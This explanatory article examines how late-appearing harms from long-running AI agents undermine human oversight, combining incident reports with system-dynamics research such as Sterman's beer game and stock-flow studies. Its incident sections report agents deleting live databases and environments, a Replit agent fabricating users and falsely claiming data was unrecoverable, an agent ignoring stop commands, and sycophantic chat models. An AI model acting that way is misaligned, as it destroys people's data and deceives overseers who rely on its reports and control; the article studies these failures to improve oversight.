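# How delayed consequences affect human oversight of long-running AI agents

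## What harms from AI agents show up late, and what are overseers asked to judge?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions as well as answer questions. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and operates other software. After each action, it reads the result and decides what to do next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such systems by their persistent objectives, planning over many steps and use of tools to affect the world outside the conversation. A long-horizon agent pursues a goal through many steps over hours, days or longer, with little human input. It might move a company's website to a new host, reorganise several years of accounts or work through a backlog of software bugs.

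The meaning of "horizon" varies a little. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) measures it in steps and treats it as a property of the task, regardless of which system attempts it. Both steps and hours matter to the overseer, since each step is another chance for a mistake, and mistakes can go unnoticed for longer when a task takes more hours.

An overseer is someone who approves, rates, monitors or corrects an agent's work. Oversight divides into three jobs, often done by different people.

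One of the overseers' jobs is to rate work during training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare candidate responses and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes similar responses more likely. Raters can see the response but not what would follow from using it, so when the work has consequences, their rating is partly a forecast.

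Another job is approving or monitoring an agent in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. The overseer has to judge whether a command or plan is safe to run under current conditions. The remaining job is correction after an incident, when the overseer traces the damage back to the action that caused it, repairs what can be repaired and decides what the agent may do from then on.

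### How long agents work alone

Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep making progress over hours, days or weeks and resume where they left off. Most measured use appears to be much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed "turns" in Claude Code, which run from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found in a software vendor's own usage data that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

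In early 2026, agents rarely worked for several hours without human input, at least in interactive coding. Turn length probably understates how much work goes unexamined, because a user who types "continue" starts a new turn but may have checked nothing. Anthropic's turn-length data also excludes agents that other companies build on its models, because Anthropic cannot link those agents' separate requests into sessions.

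METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. It measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent takes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. This matters for oversight because an agent can finish in under an hour what would take an expert most of a day, and the overseer then faces a day's worth of decisions all at once.

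### Stocks, flows and three delays

In the study of changing systems, a stock is an amount that builds up or drains, like the water in a bathtub. Unanswered emails, unreviewed code and undetected mistakes in a ledger are all stocks. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock or takes from it, like water running through the tap or the drain. The water keeps rising as long as more comes in than goes out, even while someone is slowly closing the tap.

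A latent flaw is a flawed action whose harm is not yet visible. A late harm is damage from an agent's action that becomes visible only some time afterwards. Suppose a plumber leaves a bad joint in a heating pipe and closes the wall over it. The joint leaks when the heating comes on in October, and a stain spreads across the ceiling in November. The bad joint is a latent flaw, and if an agent had done the plumber's work, the stain would be a late harm.

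The story contains three delays. The harm began months after the action, when the heating came on. It then went unnoticed for weeks while water ran behind the plaster. The correction will take weeks more to have its effect, because the wall needs time to dry after the pipe is mended.

All three appear, on a shorter timescale, in an accident that the software engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. In February 2026, Grigorev had Claude Code move a website to Amazon's cloud using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Against the agent's advice, Grigorev had put the new site in the same setup as a live course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Terraform relies on a "state file" to record what already exists, and that file was still on an old laptop. Without it, Terraform began building everything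 again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to remove only the duplicates.

During the cleanup, Grigorev copied the old files across. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then proposed to finish the job with Terraform's "destroy" command, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That seemed logical, and Grigorev let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups.

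Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The agent's own latent flaw, the swapped state file, went unnoticed for less than an hour before the "destroy" command triggered its effects. Grigorev noticed the loss quickly after checking the platform and finding it down. Recovery took about 24 hours because Amazon's support staff had to find and restore a copy that was invisible from Grigorev's account.

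Overseers have to handle each kind of delay differently. When harm comes long after an action, whoever approves the action has to predict the harm because it can't be observed yet. When harm goes unnoticed for a long time, monitoring has failed, and more or better checks can shorten the delay. A delay between correction and effect is more treacherous, because an overseer who has already acted sees no improvement and may act again, or undo a repair that was about to work. Corrections that have been started but have not yet taken effect are called the supply line, and overseers have to keep them in mind because nothing on the screen shows them.

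### Damage that accumulates

Late harms fall into at least four kinds, grouped by how the damage becomes visible. The evidence is much stronger for some kinds than for others, and the best measurements are of damage that builds up.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened to open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers matched 806 GitHub projects that had added Cursor's configuration files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others over the same months to cancel out trends common to both.

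Adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months. Code quality got worse by two measures and stayed worse. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% on average, and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%.

Warnings and complexity become harmful if they slow later work, which He and colleagues tested with a separate model of month-to-month changes. More warnings and more complexity in one month were associated with fewer added lines in the next. But the effect was too small to explain the whole slowdown, since they estimated that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost. They suspect that many developers also grew frustrated and stopped using the tool.

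When the model controlled for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so the extra warnings came largely from there being more code. Complexity was still about 9% higher. The study could not show how heavily each project used Cursor, and some comparison projects surely used other AI tools. The results come from open-source projects and from tools of 2024 and 2025, and companies with mandatory code review might fix the accumulated problems faster. Still, a manager who judged the tool after four weeks would have seen the large benefit and very little of the harm.

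A laboratory test also seems at first to show damage accumulating slowly. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built a benchmark at Microsoft called DELEGATE-52, with 310 work environments across 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Because it is hard to know what the right output would be after a long series of edits, they made every edit reversible. A model might be told to split a charity's ledger into separate files by expense category and then, in a fresh session, to merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. After ten of these round trips, or twenty delegated interactions, a scoring program written for each field compares the final document with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but changing 200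 grams to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it.

All 19 models lost content, about half of it on average by the end. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the loss of fidelity for strong models at roughly 19 to 34% over twenty rounds, and at under 1% on average for Python code. Giving four of the models tools for reading files and running code lowered their scores by about six points.

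On average, content is lost gradually, but individual runs lose it in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues counted every round trip that lost at least ten points as a critical failure and found that these few failures explained about 80% of the total damage. Between failures, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. Early checks are therefore a poor guide to later damage. For GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had suffered a critical failure after two interactions and 55% after twenty. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had both preserved about 91% of content after two interactions, but finished at 48% and 64% respectively.

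Weaker models mostly dropped content, while the strongest mostly altered it. An overseer is presumably more likely to notice a missing page than a changed figure, though nobody tested this. No person reviewed the documents between rounds, so DELEGATE-52 measures the errors that build up when no one checks, not how many a checker would catch.

Microsoft's researchers call the benchmark a stress test. They point out that commercial products add verification steps and specialised tools, and that the scores do not measure whether a user's task got done. The absolute numbers will also date quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, a model 16 months newer, preserved 71.5%. The jumps, and the finding that early rounds are weak predictors, may well hold for longer than the percentages.

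### A single flaw, triggered later

Accumulated damage worsens gradually or in several jumps, whereas a triggered flaw has no effect until a later event sets it off. Grigorev's state file is the clearest documented case of a triggered flaw. If the agent had stopped after unpacking the archive, the course platform would have kept running and nobody would have known that the file was wrong. Qi and colleagues warn in general terms that a minor error early in an agent's run can cascade into high-impact actions, and in Grigorev's case this took only one further command.

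The same accident exposed an older flaw that had nothing to do with the agent. Grigorev had assumed that the automatic backups would survive the loss of the database, and he had never fully tested a restore. Nothing in normal operation showed that the backups would disappear with the database. An overseer has no trend to watch with a flaw like this, so it stays hidden until somebody tests for it or something triggers it.

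### Harm that comes through other people's reactions

Some actions do no damage until people respond to them. The fullest discussion of this concerns chat assistants, not long-horizon agents, and the harm falls on users. Anderson and colleagues argue that systems trained on momentary approval drift towards sycophancy, which they define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. They argue that a single flattering answer does little, but many small nudges over weeks of conversations can entrench a false belief, weaken people's confidence in their own abilities or deepen their reliance on the assistant.

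In experiments, sycophantic models made users more dependent and less inclined to act for the good of others. In other research, people readily took an assistant's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve. Press accounts describe users who became delusional over days or weeks of constant conversation, some of whom were involuntarily hospitalized or jailed. Families in these accounts seldom pointed to a single catastrophic reply. Someone rating those conversations one at a time might have found nothing alarming in any of them.

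This position paper proposes that providers offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. It does not estimate how common the harm is, and the press accounts cannot show how the same people would have fared without an assistant. It does establish that the rating method misses delayed effects, because a comparison of two replies contains no information about how the user will be doing over the next month.

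A business's AI agent might close each customer complaint quickly and politely, only for a number of those customers to leave by the following spring. There is little public documentation of such a case, and applying evidence about chat users to customers or suppliers is an inference.

### Commitments that cannot be undone

An agent can send an email, accept a price or delete the last copy of a file, and the harm may appear only when the action can no longer be undone. Anthropic's researchers sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions, by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. At that average rate, an agent that made 300 calls during a long task would take two or three irreversible actions, although the true rate must differ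 greatly between, for example, a coding agent and one that answers customers.

The best-known public cases are near misses. Grigorev thought the records of older courses might be permanently lost. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a coding agent from Replit worked acceptably for eight days, then deleted 1,206 records of business executives on the ninth. It then filled the database with about four thousand fictitious users and falsely told its owner that the data could not be recovered. If the owner had believed this and not tried to recover the data, the loss would have become permanent.

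Reversibility depends partly on time, because a deletion can be undone only while a copy exists and somebody knows to look for it. Huang also describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she shut the process down by hand. The delay between her first command and the shutdown increased the number of messages deleted.

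### Approving the steps is not approving the outcome

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, 2026). The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". It had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and the engineers had not required a second person's approval, which is normally needed.

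Amazon accepts that the outage happened but disputes its cause and importance. It says an engineer's access role was misconfigured, which could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson told Reuters (Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh) that the disruption was brief. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

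On either account, a person authorised a task and no person judged the deletion, so the dispute over the word "error" matters little for oversight. The harm was probably visible immediately, as it tends to be when a live environment is deleted, and the hours were spent restoring the service.

Huang separates three levels that are conflated in such cases. People authorise tasks in ordinary language, software permissions govern single operations, and the harm occurs in outcomes. Someone could read a log of dozens of approved operations and be unable to tell what outcome they were leading to.

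Requiring approval for every step might have been enough in Amazon's case, because a request for permission to delete a live environment would make most engineers hesitate. Grigorev's case is harder. Grigorev was watching, had already caught one mistake that evening, and read the agent's reason for the "destroy" command. The reason was sound if the state file was in place, as Grigorev believed it was. Whether the command was harmless or ruinous depended on an earlier step that had scrolled past, so nobody could have judged it by looking at the command alone.

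Huang favours having people approve a desired end state before work begins. That would help when nobody has stated one, but Grigorev had already asked for the duplicates to be deleted and everything else left untouched. The Meta researcher had told her agent to suggest deletions and take no action until she agreed, but its memory system dropped the instruction. Both people had said what they wanted, and nothing checked the agent's actions against their instructions before those actions took effect.

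Judging by outcomes alone also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, observe that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as the task gets longer, because it does not show which of several hundred steps went wrong. Identifying those steps is the problem of credit assignment. Researchers have mostly responded by scoring the steps, which again means judging operations one by one.

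Grigorev's remedies cover both the steps and the outcome. Agents no longer run Terraform commands on that infrastructure, and Grigorev reads every plan and executes it by hand. Each night, an automatic job now restores the latest backup to a fresh database and runs a query to confirm that the data are readable, which checks the outcome even if nobody understood the steps.

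## How do people control a system whose responses are delayed?

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) used a board game about beer to study how people handle corrections that take time to work. Sterman estimated from the players' orders how much of the supply line (the corrections already under way) each player took into account.

Sterman uses a restaurant to show what happens when people ignore the supply line of orders that haven't arrived yet. A diner who ordered whenever hungry would ask for another meal each time the waiter passed until the first one arrived. People don't make this mistake in restaurants, but many cooks make it on electric stoves, burning food because the coils keep heating the pan after they turn the burner off.

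### The beer distribution game

MIT developed the Beer Distribution Game to introduce management students to economic dynamics. Four people sit along a board that represents a brewery's supply chain. One runs the retailer, one the wholesaler, one the distributor and one the factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews the beer. Pennies stand for cases of beer.

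In each simulated week, the players receive any beer that has reached them, fill orders as far as their stock allows, and record what they have left or still owe. Then they make their only decision, which is how much to order. It takes time for orders to travel up the supply chain and for beer to come back down. A retailer waits three or four weeks for a delivery if the wholesaler has enough beer, and longer if the wholesaler has run out and must wait for the distributor. Only the factory's delay is fixed, at three weeks, because it can brew any amount.

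Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. The team tries to minimize the total cost across all four positions. In Sterman's sessions, each player put a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest costs won it. Players could not talk to one another, and only the retailers saw what customers bought.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and four cases a week moving through each stage. The only outside change comes in week 5, when customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there. The game leader tells players the game will last 50 weeks but stops it after about 36, so that they don't change their strategy as the end approaches.

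### What the players did

Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players kept records by hand, and Sterman discarded the games with serious bookkeeping errors. That left 11 games and 44 people, a mixture of MIT students and business executives. Discarding three-quarters of the games weakens the study, but it probably makes the players' results look better than they were, because the games with the largest swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors.

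Teams' costs averaged $2,028. To find out how well a team could have done, Sterman had a computer play all four positions using a simple ordering rule and only the information the players had, and searched for the settings that cost least. With those settings, the total was $204, about a tenth as much, though perfect play might have cost even less.

| Position | Average peak orders (cases a week) | Average week of the peak | Average cost | Computer's cost |
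|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | $380 | $54 |

In virtually every game, the retailer's stock fell first, then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Each player ordered more to catch up. The worst backlogs averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer they had ordered began to arrive, stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases, and orders collapsed. An increase of four cases a week in customer orders had led factories to increase production by 28 cases a week at the peak.

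### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that people in this position order roughly as follows:

orders = max(0, expected demand + α(S′ − stock − β × supply line))

Expected demand is what the player thinks the next customer down the chain will order. Ordering that amount replaces what goes out and keeps the stock level, so it is a natural starting point, which the rest of the formula adjusts up or down. "Max(0, …)" means that orders can't be negative.

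Stock is the beer on hand, and it is negative when the player owes beer. The supply line is the beer on order. S′ is the player's target, which is the stock the player wants to hold plus an allowance for the orders normally on the way. α (alpha) is the share of the gap between target and stock that the player tries to close each week. β (beta) is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account, from 0 if the player ignores orders until they arrive to 1 if a case on order counts as much as a case in the cellar.

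Sterman meant the rule to describe the pressures on a player who can see a shortage but can't calculate the best order, not a calculation that players did in their heads. For each player, he chose the values that best matched the orders the player had actually placed. The fitted rules explained 71% of the variation in orders on average, and less than half for only six of the 44 players. When a computer replayed the games with these rules in place of the people, costs fell by only about 5%. Most of the excess cost therefore came from the players' regular habits, and little from changing their minds from week to week.

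The mean estimate of β, the fraction of the supply line that a player took into account, was 0.34, and only five players took more than two-thirds into account. Some of the individual estimates are imprecise, and 15 did not differ significantly from zero. The players also seem to have underestimated the wait. Someone who sells four cases a week and waits four weeks for deliveries needs 16 cases on order to keep inventory steady. Sterman roughly estimated that players were aiming for a supply line of 8.4 cases.

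### What a neglected supply line costs

Suppose a manager's stock is 12 cases short, deliveries take three weeks and α is 1, so the manager tries to close the whole gap at once. The table includes only orders beyond expected demand, because S′ already allows for the normal supply line.

| Share of the supply line counted (β) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
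| 1/3 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | about 25 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

With β at 0, a manager who is 12 cases short orders 12 cases in each of the three weeks before the first delivery. With β at one-third, close to the average player's value, the manager also orders 12 cases in the first week. In the second week, those 12 cases count as four, so the manager orders eight more. In the third week, the 20 cases on order count as 6.7, so the manager orders another 5.3, for a total of about 25. With β at 1, the manager orders 12 cases only once.

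When the surplus arrives, a manager who ignores the supply line makes the same mistake in reverse, cutting orders week after week until the first cut shows up in the stock. By then the cuts already made will cause a new shortage. A single step in demand can therefore set off a long series of swings.

The harm from a low β depends on α and on the length of the wait. The average player was fairly cautious, with an α of 0.26. With that α and the average β, a manager who was 12 cases short would order fewer than nine extra cases in the first three weeks and would barely overshoot. If deliveries took eight weeks, the same manager would order about 18 extra cases before the first one arrived. Waits did lengthen in the game, because suppliers ran out of beer, and each player's excess orders became the next player's demand.

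A cautious manager gains this safety but stays short of beer for longer. The computer's team had the lowest costs when α and β were both 1, which means correcting the whole gap immediately and then counting every case already on its way.

Two of the factories Sterman describes came close to the extremes of β. The player running the factory for a team called Grizzly had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. As the distributor's orders rose from four cases a week to 20, the factory ran out of beer, and the player ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of it arrived. Orders reached 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19. Stock later grew to 69 cases, just as the distributor, who also had too much beer, cut back to about five cases a week.

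The factory player on a team called Suds had a harder task, because that team's distributor's orders peaked at 50 cases. This player's α was 0.35 and β was 1.05, so the player in effect counted every case on order. The factory's orders peaked and fell before its backlog was at its worst, because the player could see that enough beer was already coming. Orders at the Suds factory rose 85% as much as its distributor's orders, while orders at the Grizzly factory rose nearly three times as much as its distributor's. The Suds player was also more cautious, so β doesn't account for the whole difference, but caution alone doesn't explain why that player stopped ordering while the backlog was still growing.

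### Blaming the customers

Players were emotional at the end of the games, and many said they had felt helpless. The game leader asked everyone to sketch how customer orders had changed over time before revealing the real pattern. Most drew a wave that rose from four cases a week to between 12 and 40, then fell to between zero and 12. The distributors and factories, who were furthest from the customers, tended to draw the biggest waves. Many players were shocked to see the real pattern, and some refused to believe it.

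The four people at the board had caused the swings in orders, but few players suggested that their own decisions were responsible. Their guesses were understandable, because a factory player sees only the distributor's orders, which did surge and collapse.

The mistake also affected how players thought they could improve. When Sterman asked, many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand. Better forecasts would probably have helped a little, but a player who knew in advance that demand would settle at eight cases would still order too much after forgetting what was already on its way. An overseer whose overlapping corrections make an agent swing between extremes might similarly blame the agent, though this is an inference, since nobody in these games was supervising software.

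The poor results in the beer game might come from the game's conditions rather than a general failing in how people handle delay. Players have little time, can't coordinate, and depend on three other people who are also making mistakes. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) removed these conditions. Each player made the investment decisions for a simulated economy alone, with complete information and unlimited time. The players still produced large cycles, and the same kind of rule explained 85% of the variation in their decisions. They again failed to allow for actions they had started that had not yet taken effect.

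It is less clear how often this happens in real companies. Sterman does not find it credible that a manager would forget about goods on order, and thinks the problem in real markets is that the supply line is spread across many competing firms. A developer planning an office block may know little about the other blocks that rivals have started, and all of them may open in the same year.

### Do shortages make people overreact?

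Panic might also explain the swings. People may order more aggressively when they owe beer than when they have some in stock, in which case α in the ordering rule would rise whenever stock went negative. Orders at Grizzly peaked in the same weeks as the backlog, which also fits this explanation.

Oliva, Abdulla and Gonçalves (2022), in *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?*, tested this idea with a new beer game experiment. They used multilevel models, which estimate the habits of individual players and of the whole group together, to avoid several drawbacks of the earlier estimates. Players with a backlog ordered less aggressively, the opposite of panic, and their orders no longer depended much on the size of the backlog. The researchers call this scope neglect. They suggest that an emotional reaction to the shortage overwhelms people's reasoning, so they fail to take in how big the problem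 is.

This finding is compatible with the supply-line error, because a player can respond weakly to the size of a backlog and still forget what is on order. It is evidence against Sterman's simplifying assumption that a player has the same α in good weeks and bad. It is also a reason not to assume that people will respond more strongly to a larger failure.

### Experiments that changed the delay

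Everyone in the beer game faces delays, so the game cannot show how they would have done without them. Other researchers have compared versions of a task with and without delays. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997. On their reading, studies using a variety of tasks found that people perform worse when the effects of their decisions are delayed, and only one, by Broadbent and Aston in 1978, found that delay had no influence.

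*Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) varied the length of the delay. People performed worse with delay, but they did not spend more time on their decisions as it grew. This suggests they did not notice that the task had become harder, since they would presumably have slowed down if they had. In an earlier experiment by Berndt Brehmer, people did take longer when there was a delay. Hsiao and Richardson point out that each of Brehmer's groups did only one version of the task, either with a delay or without, and they speculate that people may stop coping once a delay passes some length.

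Brehmer became interested in delay through industry, where operators of some processes may not see the effect of an action until hours later (Brehmer, 1989, *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*). Brehmer studied the problem with simulated forest fires. *Achieving what cannot be done*, by Brehmer and Nählinder, describes a version in which the player is a fire chief who directs eight fire-fighting units around a map of the forest, 18 squares by 18. The fire spreads with the wind and keeps growing while the units travel, so a chief who sends just enough units for the fire on the screen has sent too few.

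Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds of delay. Dead time is the time between a decision and the start of the system's response. A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect, such as the hours a crew spends driving to a fire and putting it out. An information delay is the time between an effect and the decision maker learning of it. All three feel alike to the decision maker because in each case they have acted and see no result.

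Players in Brehmer's earlier experiments found some kinds of delay harder to handle than others. They soon learned to cope with time constants by sending many units as fast as they could, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this is because players can watch the units cross the map but have to infer the other two delays.

Even when players coped, they don't seem to have learned how long things took. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students a series of fires. Some were close to the base, where one unit was enough, and others were far enough away to spread to four squares before help arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They had also moved their units around before each fire began, apparently so that they could treat all fires alike. In a second experiment, 40 students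 could not move units before a fire started. They did worse than the first group and did not distinguish between the two kinds of fire.

Whether it is safe to respond to delay by doing more depends on whether surplus corrections disappear or accumulate. Sending every fire engine at once is sensible when any that aren't needed can drive home. In the beer game, the same policy builds up excess stock, because every extra case arrives and must be paid for.

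Fire chiefs in these simulations could also delegate some decisions to their units, which might have helped with the delays. But according to Hsiao and Richardson, players in an experiment by Brehmer and Allard failed to delegate appropriately.

### Abrupt and gradual delays

Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, compared delay with other things that make a system hard to control. Each of their 24 engineering students managed T-shirt production for 40 simulated days and tried to bring the stock to 200 and keep it there. After playing a simple version and a hard one, the students were split into three groups of eight. The first group played versions with a delay of 2 to 11 days between a decision and the change in production. The second had production that responded unevenly to their instructions, and the third had a loop in which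 rising stock pushed up sales and production.

A longer delay makes some deviation from the target unavoidable, even for a perfect player. Özgün and Barlas therefore calculated the best possible result for each version and scored players on how much worse they did. Only the students whose version had delays did worse than on the simple version. Typically, a player whose stock was rising cut production to the minimum, saw no change and left it there. The stock then fell well below the target, and the player had to correct in the opposite direction.

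The length of the delay had no significant effect by itself, but longer delays did more harm the more abruptly production responded. In some versions, production began to adjust straight away and caught up gradually. In others, nothing happened for several days and then the whole change arrived at once. The result fits Brehmer's finding that people handle delays better when they can see something happening, although eight students are too few for a firm conclusion.

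### A study that found no effect

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) is the main study to find that delay had no effect. It is easy to miss because Özgün and Barlas cite it once as finding no effect and once, wrongly, as finding that delay was harmful.

In Diehl's game, players ran a factory for 30 rounds. They paid for any stock above or below zero, and for changes in production. Part of the sales followed a random path. The rest depended on production, and making more goods raised sales in some versions and lowered them in others. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect and set its delay at zero, two or four rounds. Thirteen MIT students took part, and nine finished all 13 versions.

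A stronger side effect made the players do worse, whether it raised sales or lowered them. The delay made no detectable difference. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, the nine players averaged about 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a delay of two rounds and 0.53 with a delay of four. These averages are adjusted for the players' improvement with practice.

With only nine players, Diehl could have missed a modest effect, but the three averages are so close that a large effect seems unlikely. Two features of the design might explain why the result differs from those of the other experiments. Diehl told the players the conditions before every trial, including the length of the delay, while the students in Özgün and Barlas's experiment knew only that there was a delay. Diehl's delay also applied only to the side effect of production on sales. Goods reached the inventory at once, so the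 players had no orders in transit to forget.

Other evidence makes the advance warning a less likely explanation. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, describes an experiment by Heineken and colleagues in which people had to control a temperature over 1,200 cycles. They got feedback on their actions immediately, after a short delay or after a long one, and half of them knew in advance how long the delay would be. Longer delays led to worse control, and knowing about them did not help. Even the people with the longest delay eventually got the temperature under control.

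The position of the delay is therefore the likelier explanation. Delay does most harm when it comes between a correction and the thing the person is trying to correct. This is an inference from comparing different experiments, because none of these researchers moved a delay from one place to the other while keeping everything else the same. Diehl's result also offers little reassurance about late harm from an AI agent. Diehl's players knew that the side effect existed, how strong it was and when it would arrive, and an overseer who approves a flawed action usually knows none of these things.

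## Why do people misjudge what builds up over time?

People misjudge how an amount builds up even when there is only one stock, one inflow and one outflow, all the figures are in front of them, nothing is delayed, and they have no decisions to make.

The rule is the same as for water in a bathtub: a stock rises for as long as more flows in than flows out. From one period to the next:

stock now = stock before + inflow − outflow

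A government that cuts its yearly deficit from 60 billion to 40 billion therefore still adds 40 billion to its debt.

Suppose an AI agent changes a company's software every day, and some changes are flawed. Reviewers find and fix nine flawed changes a week, and the backlog starts at zero.

| Week | Flawed changes arriving | Fixed | Backlog at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
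| 3 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Arrivals peak in week 3, but the backlog peaks at 13 in week 5. In week 7, arrivals are at their lowest, but the backlog is still as large as it was in week 3. A manager who watches the arrival rate will think after week 3 that the worst is over and may move someone to other work. If that cuts the fixing rate to seven a week starting in week 4, the backlog grows until week 6, when it reaches 18.

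The manager has assumed that the stock follows the same pattern as the flow that feeds it. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) call this rule of thumb the "correlation heuristic". They use "stock-flow failure" for the general inability to work out a stock from its flows.

The heuristic is often useful because causes and effects tend to go together. Cronin and colleagues point out that it even gives the right shape for a stock when the net inflow (inflow minus outflow) grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. It stops working when the growth slows, but someone who has relied on it throughout a rapid rise will have had no reason to distrust it.

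### The bathtub and the department store

In *Bathtub dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the water running in and draining out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water changed. Both flows followed simple patterns, but only 36% of the students answered correctly, according to Dutt and Gonzalez in *Slope of Inflow Impacts Dynamic Decision Making*.

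Most later work uses a task about a department store. A graph shows how many people enter and leave the store each minute for half an hour. Participants have to say when the most people entered, when the most left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest.

Both answers can be read from the graph without adding anything up. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13. It is emptiest at the end, because the area between the two lines is twice as large after minute 13 as before it. When the researchers asked 12 members of MIT's support staff which area was larger, all 12 answered correctly.

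Cronin and colleagues gave the task to 173 graduate students, all of whom had studied calculus. Almost all could read the graph; 96% found the minute when the most people entered the store, and 95% found the minute when the most people left. But only 44% could tell when the most people were in the store, and only 31% could tell when the fewest were.

The most common wrong answer for the fullest moment was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, and 29% of the students chose it. Only 3.5% chose minute 4, when the most people entered. Most of those who made the error had therefore looked at both lines and assumed that the stock peaked when the difference between them did. In the backlog example, both versions of the mistake give week 3 as the peak, because the fixing rate never changes.

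### Other explanations

Cronin and colleagues then tested whether something other than a misunderstanding of accumulation could explain the errors. The table shows the share of people who answered each stock question correctly.

| Explanation tested | Version of the task | When fullest? | When emptiest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load | 60 figures | 44% | 31% |
| | 24 figures | 52% | 41% |
| Graph reading | Line graph | 52% | 41% |
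| | Bar graph | 69% | 55% |
| | Table | 54% | 45% |
| | Text | 47% | 42% |
| Context | Department store | 22% | 17% |
| | Two cars | 38% | 31% |
| | Bathtub | 23% | 31% |
| Motivation | No incentive | 19% | 22% |
| | Could leave early | 16% | 13% |
| Knowledge not brought to mind | No warm-up | 8% | 16% |
| | Warm-up exercise | 27% | 38% |

The first two comparisons used MIT graduate students and the others used undergraduates at two other universities, so levels can be compared only within each explanation. None of the differences is statistically significant by the usual standard, although those for the bar graph and the warm-up came close.

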